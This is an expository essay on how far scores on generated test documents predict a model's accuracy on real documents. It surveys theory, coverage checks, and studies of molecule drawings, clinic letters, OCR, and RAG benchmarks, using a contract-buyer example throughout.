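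If the generator covers only part of the real data, no score on generated data can guarantee a model's accuracy on the rest. Suppose the supplier's program never produces handwritten amendments. Two models that agree on every typed contract will get the same score on any test the program generates, even if one reads handwriting well and the other always gets it wrong. Odunlami and colleagues prove that, if the type of model is flexible enough, some version of it is almost as accurate as possible on generated data and almost as wrong as possible on the real data that the generator misses. More generated data cannot rule this version out. Which version training produces depends on the model's design, its starting weights and the training method.

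If the generated and real data do not overlap, the same problem affects every real document. The two can look alike and still not overlap. For example, if every generated page has a pure white background and every real scan has a very slightly grey one, no page could belong to both groups. A sufficiently flexible model could then be right on every white page and wrong on every grey one.

The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, would not reveal this risk. It is the smallest average distance that the items in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In the example it would be tiny, because each page needs only a slight change of shade. Odunlami and colleagues show that the worst case remains possible however small this distance is, if nothing limits how abruptly the model's answers can change.

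A Lipschitz condition provides such a limit. It caps how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. For example, a model might answer "yes" when its score is above zero and give a generated page a score of 2. If its score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, it will also answer "yes" for every page less than half a unit away. The right answer must also stay the same within that distance. Each generated item that the model classifies correctly then has a zone around it in which the model classifies real items correctly too. The extra error on real data, compared with the best possible classifier, is at most the share of real items outside all these zones. This guarantee holds even when the two distributions do not overlap. Under similar conditions, a small Wasserstein distance also becomes useful.

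Contracts may not meet the condition well. Changing a few pixels can turn 1 March 2027 into 1 March 2021, so two nearly identical pages can need different answers. If so, the safe zone around a generated page would be very small.

### The worst case and the typical case

The proofs show that a bad model can exist, so Odunlami and colleagues also tested whether one could be built with realistic images. They used 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, a large image collection. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four image generators made new pictures from the descriptions. Three recreated the full set and the fourth made 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200.

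The researchers then trained a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and real photographs with reversed ones. It misclassified 0.5% of generated pictures and 99.25% of real photographs. Anyone who tested it only on generated pictures would have thought it excellent. If the generators had covered the full range of real photographs, the correct and reversed labels should have conflicted and prevented this. Odunlami and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that the two kinds of image barely overlap.

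They also trained 90 models of 14 types in the ordinary way, using only generated pictures. Models that made fewer errors on generated pictures generally made fewer on real photographs too. Of the four generators, Qwen-Image showed the strongest relationship, with a linear fit to error on its pictures explaining 92% of the variation in error on real photographs (r² = 0.92).

The deliberately built classifier shows that a good score on generated data, like the supplier's, cannot guarantee a good result on real data, however large the test. The ordinary models show that the score is still useful evidence, because normal training is very unlikely to produce such a classifier. Why normal training usually turns out so much better than the worst case is still an open question.

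Error rates on generated and real pictures can be highly correlated without being similar. If the real error were always one point higher than the generated error, a model with 3% error on generated pictures would have 4% on real photographs. If the real error were always ten points plus five times the generated error, the same model would have 25%. Because r² would be 1 in both cases, finding out which relationship holds requires testing models on real data. A high correlation across many models also does not settle which of two good models is better. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) found that the same model scored best on generated and real drone images in one comparison but not in another.

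These experiments used photographs of animals, and the relationship could be weaker for contracts, because changing a few pixels can change a date but not which animal a photograph shows. Ordinary training can also go badly wrong on documents. For example, the model from Patel and colleagues gave every unfamiliar cheque the same date.

The generator's omissions also matter. In another experiment with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the generated points away from the real ones. When this removed one class from the training data, the error rose almost at once to the level of guessing. When both classes remained, the models typically did much better than guessing, although results varied widely between training runs. By analogy, omitting a typeface may do little harm, but omitting a type of renewal clause may leave the model with no way to learn the answer.

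Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, are more optimistic about generated tests. They combine a few labelled real items with many generated ones, then calculate a lower limit on the model's true error by comparing its errors on generated items with those on nearby real items. On simulated and tabular data, their estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods.

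A lower limit on the error can show the contract buyer that a model is worse than she needs, but not that it is good enough. The calculation also depends on how common each kind of item is in real data, which Hoang Thanh and colleagues estimate from the generator's own output. If the generator produces the wrong mix of contracts, that estimate will be wrong.

### How much the uncovered documents could matter

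A model's overall accuracy depends partly on the kinds of documents the generator cannot produce. Suppose the generator's coverage is 70%, meaning that 70% of the target documents are of kinds it can produce, and the model is 97% accurate on those documents. They contribute 0.70 × 97% = 67.9 percentage points to overall accuracy. The other 30% of documents could contribute from 0 to 30 points, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 67.9% to 97.9%.

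| Coverage | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 98.5% |
| 70% | 67.9% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 97.3% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 97.0% |

The range is always as wide as the uncovered share. A larger generated test would measure the 97% more precisely but not narrow the range. If the buyer needs 95% overall and coverage is 70%, the model has to get about 90% of the uncovered contracts right, and only testing on real contracts can show whether it does.

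She can estimate coverage without recording any renewal dates. She could draw 100 files at random and check with the supplier whether the program could have produced each file's layout, renewal clause and kind of scan. If the answer is yes for 70 files, coverage is about 70%, plus or minus 9 points. At the low end of that range, 61%, the lowest possible accuracy would be 59.2%.

Deciding which files count as covered requires some judgement, because no real contract will match a generated one exactly. By the strictest standard, coverage might be zero. To count a file as covered, the buyer has to assume that the remaining differences, such as the exact shade of the paper, do not affect the model. The calculation also assumes that the model is 97% accurate on the covered files, which may be wrong if the buyer has more of the harder ones.

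### Checking coverage with a classifier

A classifier, here a program trained to tell real documents from generated ones, can help with this check. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) set out the general method in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The buyer collects equal numbers of real and generated contracts, trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no usable difference. Accuracy near 100% means that the two groups hardly overlap in the features it uses.

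Ben-David and colleagues use such a classifier to estimate a simpler version of the distance in their bound, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate is 2 × (1 − 2 × error rate), so a 10% error rate gives a distance of 1.6. When Odunlami and colleagues tried this check on their pictures, a classifier could tell real photographs from generated ones almost perfectly, even though many of the generated pictures looked realistic to people.

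*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows how the classifier's confidence in each document relates to the density ratio. If the two groups are the same size and a well-calibrated classifier gives a contract an 80% chance of being real, contracts like it are about four times as common among the real files as among the generated ones (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The buyer can sort her files by this probability and read those at the top, which are least like the generated ones.

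High classifier accuracy does not prove that the document model will fail, because the classifier may be using differences that do not matter, such as how a file was encoded. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (Dobhal and Singh, 2026) treats encoding-sensitive classifiers as diagnostic tools, not as clear evidence of a difference that people could see. The buyer should therefore convert both groups of documents in the same way, with the same file format, resolution and compression, before comparing them.

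Dobhal and Singh also compared two ways of choosing generated training images for models that find camouflaged animals. One picked images similar to those the model was least certain about, and the other picked at random. A classifier could easily tell the two sets apart, but models trained on them performed about equally well. Further tests showed that the classifier had detected how heavily the first method relied on a few groups of images, regardless of which groups they were. A classifier can therefore detect a difference that has no measurable effect on performance, and its accuracy alone does not identify that difference.

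Low accuracy does not prove similarity either, since the classifier may be too weak or have too few examples. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect false citations, compared generated false citations with real ones. For six of nine types, statistical tests found no significant difference in title length, number of authors or year. *HALLMARK* still does not call the two equivalent, because such tests cannot distinguish similarity from a lack of data. The classifier also receives only the documents, so it cannot detect that the supplier and the buyer define the renewal date differently.

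Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of coverage because it reflects extra kinds of document as well as missing ones. A generator might cover all the buyer's contracts but also produce many kinds she never receives, which the classifier would recognise as generated. β-recall is a more direct measure. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) describes it as the share of real items that fall within the typical range of the generated ones. Extra kinds of generated contract do not affect it in the same way. The result still depends on how the program represents each page. If it used only the text, a badly faded scan would count as covered if its transcription was correct.

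## How scores on generated pages have compared with scores on real ones

By comparing documents, the buyer can learn that her contracts differ from the generated ones, but not how much the difference lowers accuracy. To measure this synthetic-to-real gap, someone has to run the same model on generated and real documents and subtract the real score from the generated one.

Many studies that seem to report the gap between scores on generated and real pages compare training sets instead of test sets. They train one model on generated documents and another on real ones, then test both on the same real documents. The difference in scores measures how much accuracy is lost by training on generated data. Suppose the supplier's model scores 97% on generated contracts and 80% on the buyer's, while a rival model trained on real contracts scores 85% on the buyer's. Training on generated contracts lowered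 accuracy by 5 points, but the supplier's test overstated the model's accuracy on the buyer's contracts by 17. A buyer who mistook the 5 points for the gap between generated and real pages would trust the 97% far too much.

### Reading drawings of molecules

Guan and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of test sets, for the task of reading the drawings of molecules that chemists publish. Letters in these drawings stand for atoms, and lines stand for the bonds between them. The model has to convert each drawing into SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO.

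OCC also describes ethanol, so the scoring program cannot just compare two strings. It converts the model's output and the correct answer into standard identifiers and counts the drawing as right only if the identifiers match, including the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms. Output that does not describe a valid molecule counts as wrong.

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on generated drawings alone and tested it on eight sets of images.

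| Test set | Source | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean drawings | Generated with RDKit, a chemistry toolkit | 95.0% |
| CoordGen | Generated, with another program arranging the atoms | 93.8% |
| Indigo | Generated with a different toolkit | 95.7% |
| Degraded | Generated, with simulated scan damage | 91.4% |
| ACS | Journal figures | 15.4% |
| CLEF-IP | Patent figures | 12.4% |
| UOB | Hand-drawn structures | 52.2% |
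| USPTO | Patent figures | 12.2% |

The model averaged 94.0% on the generated sets and 23.1% on the real ones, a gap of 71 points. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the margin of error is only about 4 points even on ACS, the smallest real set, which has 331 images. The model did much better on UOB than on the other real sets, and the experiments do not show why.

Most of the wrong answers looked plausible. On ACS, 71.9% of the outputs described a valid molecule, but only 15.4% described the right one. More than half the outputs therefore described a valid but wrong molecule, an error that checking the notation would not catch. For the contract buyer, the equivalent would be a properly formatted date that is not the renewal date.

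### Why the other generated tests gave no warning

The 95.7% on Indigo drawings is weak evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar style, because this version had trained on drawings from several toolkits. Guan and colleagues include both CoordGen and Indigo in their multi-toolkit training data, so the test was much closer to an in-distribution one than the word "different" suggests.

Their list of models also includes an earlier version trained on drawings from a single toolkit. It scored 40.9% on Indigo and averaged 65.8% on the four generated sets. The later version, with more toolkits and simulated damage in its training data, averaged 94.0% on the generated sets, but the average on the real sets rose only from 22.1% to 23.1%. The two versions may differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of adding toolkits, but it does show that a 28-point gain on generated tests can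 come with almost no gain on real documents.

The 91.4% on damaged drawings has a similar explanation. The model was trained on images with the same kind of simulated damage, so the test measured whether it could handle that particular damage. DECIMER, a published system trained largely on generated drawings, scored only 55.0% on the damaged set but averaged 62.0% on the real ones.

Increasing the training data from 200,000 to 7 million molecules did not help either. The in-distribution score stayed between 90.0% and 91.4%, while the same models scored between 30.0% and 35.8% on drawings from PubChem, an outside database, with no steady improvement. A generated test from an independent source could thus have given some warning, although it would not have shown how well the models would do on journal figures.

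Guan and colleagues did not test those models on real documents. They also used only generated images in their controlled tests of extra toolkits, heavier damage and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct structures. If a change left the score flat in these tests, it did not help on generated drawings, but its effect on real ones is unknown.

They did use real documents to test one other change to the model trained only on generated drawings. They fine-tuned the part that processes images as well as the part that writes the answer, and the score on ACS stayed at 15.4%. The model got 11 figures right that it had previously got wrong, but it also made 11 new errors.

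### Adding real drawings to the training data

Real training images made a much larger difference. Guan and colleagues report that a version of the Qwen model with 9.5% real drawings in its training data scored 37.2% on ACS, up from 15.4%, and averaged 62.4% on the four real sets. It read real documents nearly three times as accurately as the version trained without real drawings. The generated scores alone would not have shown this difference, because the version with real drawings averaged 93.8% on the generated sets and the version without them averaged 94.0%.

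With 50.2% real drawings, the ACS score reached 45.9%. The models in this series also differed in training time and in the rest of their training data. The paper's figures for them are also inconsistent. Elsewhere, it lists the last set of scores under 70% real data, and its table of confidence intervals reports an ACS score of only 6.0% for a Qwen model with about 10% real data.

Guan and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained three base models with six different shares of real drawings, for a total of 18 runs. Each run used a collection of about 496,000 images and the same number of training steps, so real drawings replaced generated ones rather than adding to them. The table shows four of the six shares. "Real" is the average over the four real test sets, and "clean" is the score on undamaged generated drawings.

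| Real share of training data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: real / clean | InternVL3-8B: real / clean | GLM-4.1V-9B: real / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.9% / 78.4% | 2.7% / 84.4% | 16.1% / 81.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% / 76.2% | 47.6% / 79.4% | 53.9% / 76.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% / 71.4% | 61.4% / 73.2% | 65.9% / 75.4% |
| 70% | 67.4% / 68.0% | 71.2% / 70.6% | 73.4% / 71.8% |

For every base model, the first 5% of real drawings produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. Training ended after roughly 160,000 images, so 5% was about 8,000 real drawings, far more labelled documents than most contract buyers could supply. Each combination was trained only once, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

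The gap almost disappeared at 70%, partly because scores on clean drawings fell by 10 to 14 points. A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. InternVL3 had a gap of less than one point at 70% but misread 29% of the real drawings.

GLM achieved the best average on real drawings, 78.0%, after a longer training run on the 70% mixture. It scored 59.8% on ACS, still getting two in five journal figures wrong. Ignoring the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms raised that score to 70.4%, so about a quarter of the errors involved only that arrangement. Another GLM model did well on both kinds of test, but even after training on real data it averaged 95.2% on generated drawings and 68.3% on real ones, a gap of 27 points.

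Even ACS, the clearest test on unfamiliar material, may not be entirely new to these models, because about 41,000 of the 366,000 real drawings available for training came from an internal collection of figures from the literature.

The testing software can also cause part of a measured gap. Guan and colleagues found that preparing images in a way that suits one model but not another can make the gap look larger than it is. A developer who finds a gap should first check that both sets of images reach the model in the format it requires.

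### A small gap on clinic letters

Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, found much closer agreement. Their models read letters from epilepsy clinics and work out how often the patient has seizures. To generate letters, the researchers removed identifying details from ten real ones from King's College Hospital in London, then had GPT-5 rewrite them around thousands of different descriptions of seizure frequency.

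The researchers tested each model on 300 real letters from the same hospital and 1,166 generated ones. They also reported results on 150 of the real letters, chosen to make the categories more even. There were ten categories, including "unknown" and "no seizure". The score is micro F1, which here equals the share of letters the model put in the right category. The table shows two of the seven models.

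| Model | Training letters | 300 real letters | 150 real letters, more even mix | 1,166 generated letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,548 generated | 75.7% | 65.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,481 real | 76.3% | 61.2% | 56.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 1,548 generated | 74.1% | 58.0% | 69.3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 1,481 real | 74.3% | 55.0% | 44.6% |

Models trained on generated letters averaged 73.5% on generated letters and 75.1% on the 300 real ones across all seven models, so the generated test slightly understated their accuracy on real letters. Models trained on real letters averaged 50.7% on generated letters and 76.6% on real ones, a much larger gap in the same direction. The generated letters were therefore not inherently easier, and they were hard for models that had not trained on them.

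Some of that difference may come from how the models expressed their answers. Those trained on real letters gave a number of seizures per month, while those trained on generated letters explained their reasoning and gave a structured label. The generated answer key also converts "multiple" seizures to three, and a model trained only on the clinicians' labels had no obvious way to learn that convention.

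Adding 1,797 generated letters to the real training letters raised Qwen's score on generated letters from 56.2% to 81.7%, but its score on the 300 real letters only from 76.3% to 77.0%. The extra toolkits for drawing molecules also produced a large gain on the generated test and very little on real documents.

The close agreement for models trained on generated letters also depends on the mix of categories. More than half of the 300 real letters, compared with 27% of the generated ones, belonged to "unknown", which was relatively easy for the models. On the set of real letters with a more even mix of categories, Qwen scored 13 points lower than on the generated test, and MedGemma 11 points lower.

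Gan and colleagues also give results by category for a Llama model that scored 75.7% on the 300 letters. Reweighting those results to match the mix of categories in the generated test lowers the score to about 66%, but the same calculation barely changes the score if the ten categories are merged into four broader ones. The gap between generated and real scores was far smaller on clinic letters than on molecules, but whether the generated test was slightly too easy or slightly too hard depends on which set of categories is used.

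The gap in this study was probably small partly because the generated letters were based on real ones from the hospital that supplied the test letters, and partly because the models received digital text, so they had no scans to misread. The gap was small even though two neurologists could usually tell the generated letters from real ones. Each judged 60 letters, and they were right in 98.3% and 88.3% of cases.

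The researchers discarded any generated letter for which GPT-5 could not recover the intended answer. This guards against wrong labels but also removes some of the hardest letters from the test. All the real letters came from one hospital, so the results do not show how well the models would read another hospital's letters.

### Transcribing printed text

In *From Zero to OCR* (Iqbal, Malik and Pervaiz, 2026), a system trained on generated images made more errors as pages became less like those images. The system transcribes Kashmiri, which none of six widely used text-recognition programs supports. Its character error rate was 10.0% on generated pages, 18.5% on pages from a typeset book and 49.8% on damaged historical documents.

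The error rate was 13.5% on digital pages rendered by a web browser, but that test had only five pages and 1,509 characters. It was only 0.39% on individual words held out from training, but that test didn't require the system to find each word on a page. Quoting 0.39% as the system's error rate on documents would therefore be misleading, even if the documents came from the same source as the words.

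Scores on generated pages can also be too low. Iqbal and colleagues found that one common way of preparing the text removed Kashmiri vowel marks and other accents before drawing the page, while the stored answer kept them. The system was therefore penalized for missing characters that were not on the page. Correcting the fault reduced the error rate on generated pages from 35.2% to 10.2%, with no change to the model.

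*Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (Singh, 2026) tests ten existing systems on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Sanskrit. None had been trained on pages from Singh's generator. He measured accuracy with chrF++, a score out of 100 based on the short sequences of characters and words that the output shares with the correct text. All ten systems scored between 91 and 98 on 100 clean generated images. On 300 real scans, they scored between 10 and 86, and nine of the ten fell sharply. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 96.5 to 58.5.

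Most of the systems tested on images with simulated damage showed little sign there of how much worse they would do on real scans. EasyOCR, an older text-recognition program, had a character error rate of 2.8% on clean generated images and no more than 3.1% on those with blur, noise or low resolution. Its average on the real scans was 34.3%.

The generated images showed modern Hindi sentences, while the real scans showed words and short phrases from old Sanskrit books, so the difference in scores cannot all be due to generated pages being too easy. Singh acknowledges that short phrases put systems designed for whole pages at a disadvantage.

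The choice of metric also affects how bad the drop looks. Claude Opus 4.7's chrF++ score fell from 98.0 to 82.2, but its median character error rate on the real scans was zero, so it transcribed at least half of them perfectly. One wrong character lowers the score far more in a single word than in a sentence.

### What it costs to train on generated documents

Lamott and colleagues used DocDjinn to generate new documents from examples in each of eleven public datasets. They trained models on either the real or the generated documents and tested all the models on real ones. They do not report how the models scored on generated test documents, so their results cannot show whether such scores would have been misleading.

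The loss in score from training on generated documents instead of real ones varied greatly between datasets. The table gives the range of losses across models. Layout distance measures how much the generated pages as a group differed from the real ones, according to a document model's representation of their appearance.

| Dataset and task | Loss in points | Layout distance |
|---|---|---|
| KLC: extracting fields from charity reports | 2.4–3.3 | 7.98 |
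| DocVQA: answering questions about pages | 5.1–6.2 | 6.96 |
| WTQ: answering questions about tables | 7.3–12.9 | 3.13 |
| PubLayNet: finding the regions of a page | 26.8–28.6 | 2.50 |
| RVL-CDIP: sorting pages into categories | 30.1–32.5 | 8.82 |
| CORD: extracting fields from receipts | 37.1–44.7 | 36.46 |
| DocLayNet: finding the regions of a page | 39.4–43.4 | 6.35 |

The tasks use different metrics, so the losses are not exactly comparable. Generated pages that looked similar to the real ones did not reliably make good training data. PubLayNet, for example, had the lowest layout distance between generated and real pages, but its score fell by more than 26 points. For RVL-CDIP, the generator produced memos about 45% of the time and very few documents of some specialised types. Lamott and colleagues attribute the loss on DocLayNet mainly to differences in how the generated and real pages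 were labelled.

They attribute much of the loss on CORD to blur and other effects of photographing receipts, which their clean generated pages lacked. Differences in content or labelling probably mattered too, because BERT, which receives only the text, lost 44.7 points, more than the 37.1 lost by LayoutLMv3, which also receives the image. Blur could affect BERT only by causing errors in the text it received.

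A few real documents made a large difference on CORD. LayoutLMv3 scored 58.8 after training on generated receipts alone, 90.4 after training on just 100 real ones, and 92.1 after training on both. On DocVQA, it scored 66.0 with generated documents, 43.6 with 100 real ones, and 65.8 with both. Real examples helped most where the model had not learned from the generated ones something that the task required.

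*How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?* (2026) tests whether generating pages that resemble the target documents helps. One training set consisted of reconstructed real printed Thai pages, and another came from a different kind of source. On real printed pages, training on the reconstructed pages gave a median character error rate of 1.82%, compared with 5.07% for the other set and 1.31% for real pages.

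The median describes a typical page, but real training data still prevented more of the severe errors on the worst pages. Matching the source also gave no advantage when the system read pieces of a page instead of the whole page. The error rate was 15.59% with the reconstructed data and 5.52% with the less similar data.

### What separates small gaps from large ones

Adding real training data is the best-supported way to reduce the gap, because Guan and colleagues varied the share of real data while keeping the total amount of data and the training the same. They saw the same pattern with all three base models, though only for drawings of molecules.

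Generating documents from the right source also seems to help, as it did with the clinic letters and whole pages of Thai, but it is not enough by itself. Lamott and colleagues started from real receipts in the same dataset, and their models still did badly on CORD. The generator has to reproduce the features the task depends on, and a general measure of similarity may not show whether it does.

A very high score on generated items can mean that the generator makes them too uniform. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained the same type of image classifier separately on pictures from each of 13 generators, then tested each classifier on new pictures from its own generator and on real photographs. The four classifiers that scored above 97% on generated pictures scored at most 22.1% on real ones. The four that scored lowest on generated pictures, between 51.6% and 83.2%, all scored at least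 28.2% on real photographs.

This does not contradict the finding by Odunlami and colleagues that models with fewer errors on generated pictures usually make fewer on real ones, because they compared different models on the same generated test. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, each test came from a different generator, and some were much easier than others. The supplier's 97% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied his contracts are.

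The same drop in reading accuracy can lower a score a little or a lot, depending on how many parts the metric requires to be correct. Suppose a model must read 30 features correctly to get a drawing right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each feature falls from 99.8% to 95.2%, the share of whole drawings it gets right falls from about 94% to about 23%. For a date with three parts, the same change would lower exact match from 99.4% to 86.3%. The 71-point gap for molecules may therefore reflect a much smaller drop in how well the model reads each part, and a contract model with a similar drop could have a smaller gap.

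These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in their tasks, models, metrics and real documents. Scanning and photography probably matter as well, but none of these comparisons isolates their effect. The buyer also has no standard number of points to subtract from 97%. Even on the same drawings, DECIMER and the Qwen model trained only on generated data both scored above or very close to 95% on clean generated images, but averaged 62.0% and 23.1% on real ones.

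## Using generated tests to compare models

If the buyer only has to choose between models, she may not need to know how far the generated test overstates their accuracy. If five suppliers offer her models and the test is too easy for all of them, it could still rank the best one first. This is the strongest argument for generated benchmarks, because it requires only that they rank models in the right order.

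### Accuracy on the line

The evidence for this idea comes from image classification, in work that predates current document models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another standard collection of labelled pictures. They took pictures from the same sources as the original developers and repeated the original selection and labelling steps. Every model still lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, however, and a simple formula predicted the new scores from the old ones. For CIFAR-10 it was:

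new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

For each extra point on the original test, models scored about 1.7 points higher on the new one. By this trend, a model that scored 93.5% on the original test should score 85.3% on the new one, and the model with that score got 85.2%. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had merely tuned them to the old test pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

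In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern between sources that differed more. They trained many models on one source, then tested each on held-out items from that source and on items from another. They plotted each model's accuracy on the second source (out-of-distribution) against its accuracy on the first (in-distribution).

Before a straight line was fitted to the data, each accuracy was converted with the probit function, which gives its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97% becomes 1.88. The conversion stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

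The fit was very close in several cases. The line explained 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it (R² = 0.997), and 98.4% across 162 models tested on satellite images from 2002–2013 and from 2016–2018. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation. Each of two classes is a cloud of points with the same spread in every direction, and a model separates the clouds with a flat boundary. In the new source, the distance between the centres of the clouds changes by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ. The centres also move in a random direction, but with enough dimensions this movement almost certainly runs nearly parallel to the boundary and has little effect. So:

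probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α ÷ γ) × probit(original accuracy)

In one of the simulations, α is 0.7 and γ is 1. If the buyer's contracts differed from the generated ones in this way, a model that scored 90% on the generated test would score 81.5% on her files, and one that scored 97% would score 90.6%. Both generated scores would be too high, but they would rank the models correctly. She could also predict a sixth model's real score from its generated score, but only after someone had tested several models on real contracts to find the slope of the line.

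### Where the line breaks

The explanation also suggests when the pattern should fail. The change between sources might not be random with respect to the models, for example if someone picks items that these models get wrong. The spread might grow more in some directions than in others, or some models might have trained on other data that resemble the new source.

Miller and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures and compared models' accuracy on the original and noisy versions. When the noise had the same strength in every direction, a line relating the two accuracies explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise followed the pictures' own pattern of variation, the line explained 93%. Damage from a scanner may not follow the pattern of variation among clean pages either, so accuracy on clean pages may be a weaker guide to accuracy on scanned ones.

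The worst failure was on images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs.

One possible cause was that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other. To test this, the researchers made altered copies of a small number of CIFAR-10 pictures. When these copies filled the test set, models with the same test score varied much more in their results on other data than when the copies filled the training set. A test with 2,000 contracts built from 20 templates may have the same weakness.

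The line relating scores on two tests can also differ between models with different training histories. Some classifiers were tested on CIFAR-10 zero-shot, meaning they had trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10. They lost less accuracy on the reproduced test than models trained on CIFAR-10 that had scored the same on the original test.

A generated test can therefore favour a supplier's model that was trained on documents from the same generator over one that was not, as happened with the clinic letters that Gan and colleagues studied. Even when models are trained identically, a generated test can still rank them wrongly. Guan and colleagues trained three base models only on generated drawings of molecules, and the models' ranking on clean generated drawings was the reverse of their ranking on real ones. The two rankings matched when 70% of the training drawings were real.

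Shortcuts are another cause. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the points form a crescent instead of a line when the training data contain a spurious correlation that a model can use as a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the relationship negative, so that models with better in-distribution scores do worse elsewhere. Shortcuts can also make it negative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such reversals outside artificial examples.

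*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a recent exception, examined what happens when the distribution of answers across data sources changes after training. Across five training runs with different random seeds, a model's accuracy on its worst group before the change did not reliably predict its worst-group accuracy afterwards. Generated contracts can easily contain shortcuts of this kind, as the cheques all dated 2024 did.

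The buyer may not be able to detect the problem without recording the right answers for her files. When accuracy follows a line, the share of items on which two models agree tends to follow the same line, and she can measure agreement on unlabelled documents. But *Accuracy on the Curve* found that, with a spurious correlation, agreement lay above accuracy, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting out-of-distribution performance, found that current methods worked much better on subsets without strong spurious correlations and failed on datasets with them, where the buyer most needs a warning.

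### A high rank correlation can still pick the wrong model

Studies that compare two orderings usually report a rank correlation. A common one, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of models and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table shows invented scores for the buyer's five models.

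| Model | Generated contracts | Buyer's contracts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 84% |
| B | 96% | 88% |
| C | 93% | 81% |
| D | 88% | 74% |
| E | 80% | 65% |

Five models make ten pairs. Nine pairs are in the same order on both tests and only A and B change places, so tau is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. A straight line through the five points would explain 95% of the variation in the real scores. Yet a buyer who chose the model with the highest score on the generated test would choose model A, which gets 4 more dates wrong in every 100 contracts than model B does.

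The correlation is high mainly because D and E are much worse than the rest, which almost any test would reveal. If D and E had swapped places instead of A and B, tau would also be 0.8, but the buyer would lose nothing. A rank correlation weights every pair equally, while she cares mostly about the pairs near the top.

The generated test does not clearly separate A from B. Their scores differ by 1 point, and with 2,000 independent contracts, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.1 points if the models' mistakes are unrelated. The buyer could reasonably drop D and E on this evidence and test the other three on her own contracts.

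Models with similar scores also changed rank in the ImageNet study. The model that came first on the original test fell to third on the new one, and the fourth rose to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new test after rounding, so choosing the original winner would have lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Rankings are also more likely to agree by chance when they contain few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of these give a tau of at least 0.8, so a random order would reach that level about 4% of the time. With four models, one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.67, and a random order would match or exceed that one time in six.

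### Generated questions about documents

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested the claim directly on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. They used two public collections based on Wikipedia and two company collections about software products. For each collection, they compared 94 to 100 human questions with 100 that GPT-4o wrote from the documents.

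The first experiment compared four systems that used the same answering model and differed only in their search settings. One retrieved a single passage, one retrieved up to five, one retrieved up to ten, and one always retrieved ten, however poorly they matched the question. The two question sets ranked these systems similarly on most measures. Average tau was 0.84 for BLEU, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference, and 0.67 for two other measures of similarity to the reference.

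The comparison covered only four systems, and van Elburg and colleagues did not test whether the agreement could be due to chance. The task was also fairly easy, because retrieving more passages generally helped with both kinds of question.

The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The models' ranking on generated questions often differed from their ranking on human-written ones. Tau was near zero or negative for some combinations of dataset and measure, so the generated questions sometimes favoured models that did worse on the human-written ones.

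The researchers suggest two causes. Generated questions were simpler and more specific than human ones, and this may affect models differently depending on their writing style. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have favoured its own style. The first experiment avoided both problems because every system used the same answering model. The model rankings also differed on measures that do not use a reference answer, so differences between the human and generated reference answers cannot fully explain the result.

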